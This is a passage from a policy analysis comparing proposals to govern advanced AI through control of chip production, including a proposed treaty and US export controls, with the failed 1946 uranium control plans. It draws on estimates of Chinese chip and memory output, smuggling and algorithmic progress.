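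The council's first members would be the United States and China. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, where companies control important steps in chipmaking, would not have seats unless the council expanded. Belgium's absence from the UN commission was a similar problem in 1946. Taiwan is especially difficult because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States, and suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

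The treaty could still work if a member country opened a new chip factory and declared it. Inspectors would have another site to visit, and the council would have had to approve the equipment. The table shows what would happen if a country outside the treaty learned to make its own advanced chips.

| Provision | Effect of chip production outside the treaty |
|---|---|
| Tracking every new chip from the factory | Fails for the outsider's chips |
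| Refusing to sell chips to outsiders | Loses most of its force |
| Refusing to sell them equipment | Still slows expansion if the outsider depends on imported machines |
| Limiting annual production | Still binds members, but they could fall behind the outsider |
| Registering and inspecting existing chips | Still works in member countries |
| Limiting the size of training runs | Still binds members |
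| Restricting research | Does not depend on where companies make chips |
| Sanctions or force against a dangerous project | Remain possible, but governments would have to find the project without factory records |

Members might also stop obeying the provisions that bind only them if an outsider could use its own chips to train a superintelligent system. The plan is based on the claim that one such system anywhere would endanger everybody, so members would be giving up valuable technology without getting the protection they had joined for.

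Scher and colleagues recognize that their assumption could stop being true, and they list looser supply chain bottlenecks among the developments that become more likely the longer governments wait. They argue that the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it soon, and that members could then prevent new producers from emerging. The consultants, by contrast, could not have stopped prospectors from finding ore that was already in the ground.

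The treaty would have drawbacks even if the chip provisions worked. In a version of the proposal presented at a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They also say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### Non-proliferation or monopoly

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare several kinds of control. One is a non-proliferation regime, in which countries that have a dangerous technology keep it from spreading and accept rules on their own use of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for powerful military technology, although it might work less well for AI than it did for nuclear weapons.

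Another option is an international monopoly, which they note many scholars and policymakers preferred in the early nuclear period. They argue that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than an agreement to restrict AI development, though governments might have to give up some sovereignty. One possible reason, suggested by the 1946 "red light", is that inspectors would only need to find out whether anyone outside the monopoly was developing advanced AI, not judge whether each project was peaceful.

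Neither a non-proliferation regime nor an international monopoly has to rely on controlling chips, but both would be easier to run if few places made them. Countries in the regime could refuse to sell chips to others, and the monopoly could buy the output of the leading factories or take them over. If chips became available elsewhere, the regime would lose its control over supply but could keep its rules on use. The monopoly would keep its exclusive legal right to develop advanced AI, but it would need less monitoring only to a lesser extent, because it would have to search for rivals that no longer needed its chips.

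Emery-Xu and colleagues also find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This difficulty has little to do with chips, and it counts against the MIRI treaty as well, since the treaty would require the two leading countries in AI to stop at the same time.

### American export controls

The United States already uses the concentration of chipmaking to limit China's access to AI chips, without an international agreement. In October 2022 the Department of Commerce began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in 2023 and added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The rules cover many chips made outside the United States if the factories use American technology, which allows the department to restrict what TSMC makes for Chinese customers.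 The Dutch government has separately kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China.

The chip rules have been less stable than the treaty's drafters would want their own rules to be. In January 2026 the department replaced its usual refusal with case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200. Companies lose sales under such controls, so they have a reason to lobby against them.

If China could make enough chips as good as those it wanted to import, limits on selling it chips would only deprive American companies of business. The equipment controls would work for longer, because a Chinese factory might make good chips with machines it had already bought but would need more machines to increase production and replace worn-out ones. Those controls would stop working once China could make the equipment itself. Controls on both chips and equipment could still slow a country that made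 some of its own chips but not enough.

Export controls resemble the Combined Development Trust more than the Atomic Development Authority because, like the Trust's purchases of uranium, they do not need the rival's consent. But they give China a reason to develop its own supply of chips, and they do not let the United States see what China is building. A treaty would offer China access to chips in return for inspection.

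### Chips compared with uranium

The evidence that supply is concentrated is much better for chips than it was for uranium. The consultants relied on what geologists apparently thought about unexplored places, whereas the companies that sell chipmaking equipment know who bought it. An estimate that TSMC makes 90 per cent of the most advanced processors could be somewhat wrong, but another country is unlikely to have a large advanced chip industry that nobody has noticed.

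TSMC's 72.5 per cent share of contract chipmaking measures only current sales. Like Groves's figure of 97 per cent for uranium output, it doesn't include what other countries might produce later.

Chip factories are expensive, but a large country can afford to build them. TSMC spent $40.64 billion on plant and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That is roughly what the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's money. A rival would also need suppliers, experienced engineers and years of practice. Control through chips therefore has an advantage that the Authority did not have, because other governments can see a new industry coming and refuse to sell it essential machines. The disadvantage is that a country without chip factories can try to build them, whereas geology limits which countries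 have uranium ore.

#### Chips stay in use

A reactor or an enrichment plant needs more uranium to produce more bomb material, so closing the mines would eventually stop production, but the bomb material already made would remain usable for a very long time. Unlike uranium ore, a chip can be reused for many training runs, but it eventually breaks, and newer chips do the same work for less money. Cutting off the supply of new chips would therefore gradually weaken a secret AI programme, whereas closing the mines would not weaken an existing stock of plutonium.

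But obsolescence would help less under a treaty that limited chip production. Owners usually replace working chips because better ones are available. If new chips were scarce, owners would keep the old ones running, and an H100 would still perform as many calculations a second as when it was new. The prohibited level would also stay the same unless the treaty's technical staff lowered it.

#### The market for chips

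Uranium had little commercial use in 1946, but the market for advanced chips is very large. TSMC earned $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Almost $32 billion of that, or 68 per cent, came from high-performance computing, which includes AI and other uses. All the Manhattan Project's uranium cost about $500 million in today's money.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) considered the role of private companies in AI one of the main reasons the nuclear comparison could mislead. Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies develop most AI and would probably keep doing so whatever governments did. They also thought governments could control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry than the AI supply chain. A large chip market creates owners who will resist controls or want compensation, and it lets a secret programme pass off its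 chip purchases as ordinary business. Sales also pay for new chip factories, as military demand paid for uranium prospecting in the 1950s.

Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about the disruption. They accept that foundries use some of the same processes for phone chips and AI chips, but argue that inspectors could easily tell the two apart by features such as the large amount of high-bandwidth memory attached to AI chips. Elsewhere they admit that a chip's function is hard to judge from the outside, so inspectors would probably need to see designs or watch the packaging, both of which companies would regard as trade secrets. Inspectors would have faced a similar problem at South African gold mines.

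*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a sharper objection by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses, whereas military and civilian AI are closely connected and often work in the same way. They conclude that verification would expose too many military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading countries and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware. This plan would also depend on there being few chip suppliers, because a country could avoid the cartel's standards by buying chips from a company outside the cartel.

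Their objection is strongest against rules that distinguish military from civilian uses. The MIRI treaty mostly avoids that distinction by limiting the size of training runs whatever their purpose, just as the 1946 plan prohibited all national uranium mines. Inspectors would still have to enter sensitive data centres to measure what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues would allow them less physical access there and rely more on instruments.

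#### Poor ore and slower chips

The consultants left "useful quantities" of uranium undefined. The MIRI treaty is more precise because it measures a group of chips by its total computing power. A group of more than 160 chips, each one-tenth as fast as an H100, would have to be in a declared facility. The Chinese company Huawei already sells a system that links 384 of its own chips, and Scher and colleagues list it among the systems the treaty would cover.

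But their evidence about production concerns the best chips. TSMC's 90 per cent share and ASML's monopoly do not show how many countries could make slower chips in large numbers. The treaty defines an "advanced" chip as one made with a 28-nanometre process or newer, and would restrict sales to outsiders of even ordinary chips of this kind. Many more factories can make these than can make five-nanometre chips. Like a mine working poor ore, a programme that used slower chips might be easier to find, because it would need more chips, more electricity and more elaborate connections.

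#### No law of physics

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability, whereas better engineering could not remove a bomb programme's need for uranium. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, training a system that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about one-eightieth as much, and 16 H100s could do it in nine days instead of two years. Progress could be much faster if researchers found a new method.

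The treaty would restrict research as well as chips because, without the research restrictions, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall every year until it covered ordinary computers, even if every advanced chip still came from Taiwan.

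## How long can control through chip production last?

Chip production will probably stay concentrated until at least 2030, which would let the United States and its allies keep a rival's total computing power well below their own. Control through chip production will work for less time under a treaty that depends on finding every group of chips able to train a dangerous system, because such a group can be small and will need fewer chips each year. Scher and colleagues think it could take decades before researchers can build superintelligence safely, and they want their agreement to last until then, but the production forecasts below stop at 2030.

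### What China can make

China has the largest programme to make AI chips without foreign suppliers, and Huawei, a telecommunications company, is its leading chip designer. The table gives estimates of Huawei's output from *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, which measure theoretical computing power, so two chips that are each half as fast as an H100 count as one H100-equivalent.

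| Year | Nvidia | Huawei | Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 23 million | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Nearly 100 million | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2030, if Chinese memory production grows very fast | No estimate | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Nvidia will make about four times as many chips as Huawei in 2026, and each Nvidia chip is much faster. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, deliberately used assumptions that favoured Huawei and still estimated that the total computing power of its chips would be 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The Council was arguing for export controls, but Epoch AI's more detailed model gave a similar result.

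Huawei itself reports faster progress. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), the company says its next chip, the Ascend 960, will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. But Huawei will still need memory for the chip.

China's chip output in 2026 also depends on foreign parts. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year will have Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and another 750,000 will have a slower kind. The Manhattan Project also drew on stockpiles.

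### Memory

CXMT is the main Chinese producer of high-bandwidth memory. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard, cites two unnamed people who put CXMT's yield, the share of its chips that work, at 20 to 30 per cent and SK hynix's at around 70 per cent. At those yields, CXMT must start between 2.3 and 3.5 times as many chips as SK hynix for each one it can sell. One of the two people said that in tests CXMT's memory performed more like SK hynix's previous generation.

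Outside observers are also cautious about China's progress in high-bandwidth memory. ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported in April 2026 that CXMT was behind schedule on an older type of this memory and was ordering only enough materials for samples. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* quoted a Counterpoint Research analyst who called the company's ability to make high-bandwidth memory "unproven at scale". In late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make the memory in volume. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Huawei chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026 may be too high.

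But CXMT can afford to keep trying. Tom's Hardware reports that the company made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from ordinary memory, and that its planned factories could double its capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month.

### Processors and the machines that print them

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces seven-nanometre-class processors. Its best process fits 113 million transistors, the switches in a chip, into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030.

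Chinese plans for the quantity of chips are more ambitious. MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026), citing a report by Nikkei Asia, puts China's capacity for seven- and five-nanometre chips at 20,000 wafers a month, with targets of 100,000 within one or two years and 500,000 by 2030. The figures come from unnamed sources. The site also mentions a rumour that only 30 per cent of SMIC's seven-nanometre chips work.

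Such growth would take many more machines, and China has begun to make some of its own. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai plans to build about five deep-ultraviolet machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. These are the older kind. An unnamed source told Reuters that they need more testing and are far from matching ASML's.

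China also has a prototype EUV machine. According to Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, engineers in Shenzhen finished it in early 2025, using some parts from old ASML machines. It produces EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters reported on it. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* quotes Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, who thinks China could demonstrate one EUV machine but probably not develop a version for mass production within ten years. ASML took decades to develop one, and Nikon and Canon, which once led the industry, never did. Chinese work on components supports his doubts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that a startup exhibited a light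 source in Shanghai in 2026 and claimed an output of 15 watts, but did not switch it on. ASML has sold 250-watt sources since about 2018.

Forecasters should still be careful. The head of ASML wrongly predicted in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to get as far as the Shenzhen prototype, and Western analysts made the same kind of mistake about Soviet uranium in the 1940s. But getting from a prototype to production looks much slower for EUV machines than it was for low-grade uranium ore. South Africa opened its first uranium plant about five years after chemists found an effective process.

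### Slower chips as poor ore

A programme can use chips from older factories, like low-grade ore, if it accepts higher costs. Suppose a Chinese company wants to match 10,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips with Huawei's Ascend 950.

| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 67,500 | 6.75 |
| Cost of the chips | $400 million | $1.35 billion | 3.4 |
| Power | About 19 MW | About 71 MW | Between 3 and 4 |

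The chip numbers and costs follow from Epoch AI's figures. A B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion low-precision operations a second and costs about $40,000. An Ascend 950 can perform 2 quadrillion, and Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 because Huawei has not published one.

The power figures are rougher. Nvidia's is based on an assumed draw of about 140 kilowatts for a rack of 72 B300s. Huawei's comes from a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the chips there, equal to 81,000 H100s, use 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. An Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100. The data centre has older Ascend chips, so new ones may need less power than the table shows.

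The comparison also depends on what the chips are used for. Nvidia's better software lets customers use more of a chip's top speed, which would widen the gap. But running a finished AI system often depends more on how fast data moves between memory and processor, and the two chips cost about the same for the same data speed.

Slower chips are much less of a handicap than poor ore was. South Africa had to mine about 4,500 tonnes of gold ore to get as much uranium as the Manhattan Project got from one tonne of Congo ore, whereas fewer than seven Ascend 950s can replace a B300. But South African companies were already digging up the rock for gold, while Huawei cannot make enough chips for its existing customers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the Inner Mongolian data centre has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.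 Colossus 2 must therefore have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, which is more than that of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026 combined.

Slower chips are a greater danger to the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Within a month, about 390 H100s or 780 Ascend 950s could exceed its limit of 10²⁴ operations. The Ascends would cost around $16 million and use less than a megawatt, as an ordinary factory might. They would be about one in every 1,900 chips that Huawei makes in 2026. Slower chips make a very large project easier to find, but they would hardly help inspectors find one this small.

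If China joined the treaty, its own production would matter mainly if it later left.

### Chips that go astray

Inspectors at a factory can record where a chip is supposed to go, but it may end up somewhere else. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and nearly 1,700 times what a prohibited month-long training run would need.

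The range is wide because the evidence is indirect. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with smuggling worth about $3 billion, but trade records can also differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which estimates of the chips they own do not include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that they owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Factory records would not show who is renting a chip, because the chip stays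 at its registered address.

### Doing more with fewer chips

Researchers disagree about how quickly better training methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The table shows what this range would mean for the treaty if its research restrictions failed and progress continued at the same rate.

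| Compute needed halves every | Fall each year | Time until 16 H100s can do the work of 390 | Time until 10²² operations do the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 81% | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 65% | 3.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 45% | 5.4 years | 7.8 years |

Within two to five and a half years, a legal, unmonitored group of chips could take one month to train a system that would take it 390 months today, without anyone smuggling chips or building a factory.

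Progress may be slower for small projects. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the improvements separately and found that most of the gain came from methods that help more as compute grows. Owners of a few chips would then have gained much less than average, which would give the treaty more time. But a single new method suited to small groups of chips could then make the forecast wrong.

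#### Training in several places

Companies normally train a large AI system in one data centre because the chips must exchange data constantly, but researchers are reducing that need. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the system and only occasionally combines its results with the others'. With eight groups, the method worked as well as ordinary training with about 500 times less communication, though the researchers tried it only on small systems.

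Claims about larger networks are harder to check. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data centre company Introl, repeats a Chinese claim that a network linking 40 cities reaches 98 per cent of a single site's efficiency, but offers no independent test.

Even modest progress could weaken the treaty, because 25 legal groups of 16 H100s have enough chips for a prohibited run in a month. Using them together would break the rules, but to detect this, inspectors would have to link 25 small sites that each looked lawful. The same progress would also make slow connections between chips, one of the treaty's proposed safeguards, less of an obstacle.

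#### Published systems

A government may not have to train a system if a company has published a good one. Chinese companies often let anyone download their systems' weights, the numbers that training produces. Scher and colleagues think that the best Chinese company would catch up with today's leading American companies in about six months if the Americans stopped. If it published the resulting system, a country with few chips could run a system not far behind the best and adapt it with a little extra training.

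Limits on new training would stop the problem from getting worse but could not recall model weights that have already been published. Bomb material was easier to control in this respect because nobody could copy plutonium.

### Why the lead could still last

Leading companies are also using more compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable systems had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a country with one twenty-fifth of the leaders' compute would need about two years and three months to reach the scale of their current training runs, and by then the leaders' runs would be larger.

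Control through chips can therefore keep a country behind the leaders without stopping it from gaining the abilities they have now. That would meet the goal of export controls but not that of the treaty, which aims to keep countries from gaining those abilities. The treaty would also stop the leaders from increasing the size of their training runs, so an outsider would be catching up with a fixed target.

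The shortage of high-bandwidth memory keeps chip controls effective for longer. The Standard reports that Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for this memory from unofficial channels, and that Huawei and three other companies have raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

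Even if Huawei could get enough memory, its processors would still hold it back. In 2026 Nvidia has access to about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei could get from Chinese factories. Epoch AI expects this gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 times to nine times, because Nvidia's processors will improve faster than Huawei's.

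A country that wants its own chips must therefore catch up at several stages at once. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and its mirrors alone take months to make. No stage of producing uranium was nearly as hard to copy. Once chemists had learned to extract the metal cheaply from poor ore, mining companies in many countries could use the method.

### Do export controls speed up Chinese production?

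Critics of export controls argue that the controls create the Chinese competition they are meant to prevent. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends letting Nvidia and its American rival AMD sell China highly capable chips, though not their best, so that China has less incentive to improve its own. If Huawei's chips became nearly as good as American ones, other countries might build their AI industries around Huawei's.

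Sales figures support part of this argument. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) cites a survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, whose companies planned to raise the share of their AI chip budgets spent on local products from 30 to 46 per cent within a year. SMIC could raise prices because its customers had no alternative supplier.

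High demand encourages investment, as guaranteed prices did for uranium in the 1950s. But the critics cannot show what China would have done without the controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports only a correlation between the controls and faster Chinese chip production. China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before October 2022, and its government also tells companies to buy local products. Some critics also have a commercial interest. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reports that ASML's finance chief warned that a proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would push China to build its own machines. ASML would also lose sales if Washington tightened the rules.

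Supporters of the controls point to China's limited chip output. The Council on Foreign Relations says that SMIC lacks the equipment to get past seven-nanometre production, and that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's computing power. The hundredfold figure is hard to reconcile with the Council's own figure of 2 per cent for 2027, unless the increase starts from a much lower level of production. Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with the smaller claim that Huawei is far behind and losing ground.

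The two sides partly measure different things. Critics look at how much China spends and how many local chips it buys, while supporters look at how much computing power it produces. The evidence to late 2026 suggests that controls have raised spending and local chip purchases while still holding down computing power. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, concludes that controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts.

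The United States could also sell China more chips while still restricting the machines for making them. This would answer much of the Brookings argument, but it would immediately give China more computing power.

Relaxing the controls might not reverse China's move to domestic chips. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, cites industry observers who call the move irreversible whatever Washington does. The article appeared in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, which has a reason to discourage controls by calling them useless. The claim is still plausible, because a company that has been cut off once will want a local supplier even if imports resume.

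### Designing for the end of concentration

#### Registering chips now

Scher and colleagues would register existing chips as well as track new ones. The uranium planners could not do the same for undiscovered ore, because there were no records of it. A chip register would remain useful after production spread, since inspectors would still know about the older chips.

The register becomes harder to compile every year. Nvidia's output in 2026 alone is equivalent to 23 million H100s, and many of those chips will change hands. The uncertainty range for chips smuggled into China is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, so the first register could miss chips on that scale even if every legitimate owner answered honestly.

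International inspectors faced a similar task in South Africa, which built a few atomic bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. They had to use old operating records to determine whether the government had declared all its enriched uranium. They could do this because the government cooperated and had made the material at only a few plants. A register of chips would need similar cooperation from thousands of owners.

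#### Controls at several stages

A treaty that required monitoring of chip factories, memory factories, equipment makers and data centres would not fail just because one of them spread to new countries. Similarly, the safeguards that the UN Atomic Energy Commission proposed in 1946 would not have failed just because uranium proved plentiful.

The Chinese evidence supports this approach, because the stage that limits production keeps changing. A government that relied only on its control of advanced processors would have overlooked memory, which is holding Huawei back most in 2026.

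Controls at several points in the chip supply chain could all fail together, because a country that built a complete chain of its own would escape every one of them. The treaty would therefore need at least one control that works on chips from any source, such as searching for large data centres by their electricity use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Regulators could reach most chips through these five owners even if more companies made chips, though secret projects would presumably avoid using these owners.

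#### Reviews on a fixed schedule

A treaty could require its members to check every year or two whether chip production is still concentrated. They could look at the yield of Chinese memory factories, the number of chips made in countries outside the treaty and the smallest number of chips that could train a dangerous system. The consultants of 1946 wanted their plan to be flexible, but they set no date or measurement that would force anyone to reconsider their assumption that uranium ore was scarce.

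Reviews achieve little if members cannot change the rules. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have met every five years since 1975 to review it, but the Additional Protocol, which provides for tougher inspections, came only in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. States can still choose whether to adopt it.

Scher and colleagues try to avoid this delay by giving few countries a say in changes, beginning with the United States and China. Two governments can agree faster than 190, but either could block a change that hurt its own industry. A Chinese breakthrough in chipmaking would be the best reason for a review, but China could veto the response.

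#### Limits that move

The treaty's limits on training could fall as methods improved. Scher and colleagues allow for changes both during the negotiations and after the agreement takes effect.

If the compute needed for given abilities halved every eight months, the treaty's upper limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations in about four and a half years to keep prohibiting those abilities. The treaty would then prohibit projects that universities and small companies could run without permission when it began, and inspectors would have to look for groups of chips too small for intelligence agencies to find reliably.

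Changes to a numerical limit would at least be explicit, whereas the term "useful quantities" in the 1946 plan could have come to cover more deposits without anyone rewriting the rules. With a numerical limit, governments have to decide whether to accept such growth, but the larger number of sites is no easier to inspect.

#### Using the time

The most promising remedy is to use the years when chip production is concentrated to develop checks that will still work after it spreads. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors physical access to chips at first, while engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips to show what the chips were doing. A few manufacturers could build these mechanisms into nearly every new chip. A later manufacturer outside the treaty would leave them out, so after production spread, they would remain only in chips that treaty members had already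 made or still controlled.

Other checks do not depend on who makes the chips. For example, inspectors could interview AI researchers and protect whistleblowers. In the longer version of the proposal, Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research the treaty would restrict. That group is small enough to monitor, but it could grow, and AI systems may take over some of the work. Emery-Xu and colleagues are less hopeful about verification in general and argue that some difficulties in checking limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution.

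The history of uranium suggests that this work takes a long time. International inspection of enrichment and plutonium became widespread only after 1970, more than twenty years after the UN negotiations failed. Epoch AI forecasts a large Nvidia lead through about 2030, so governments would have only about three years even if they began in 2027.
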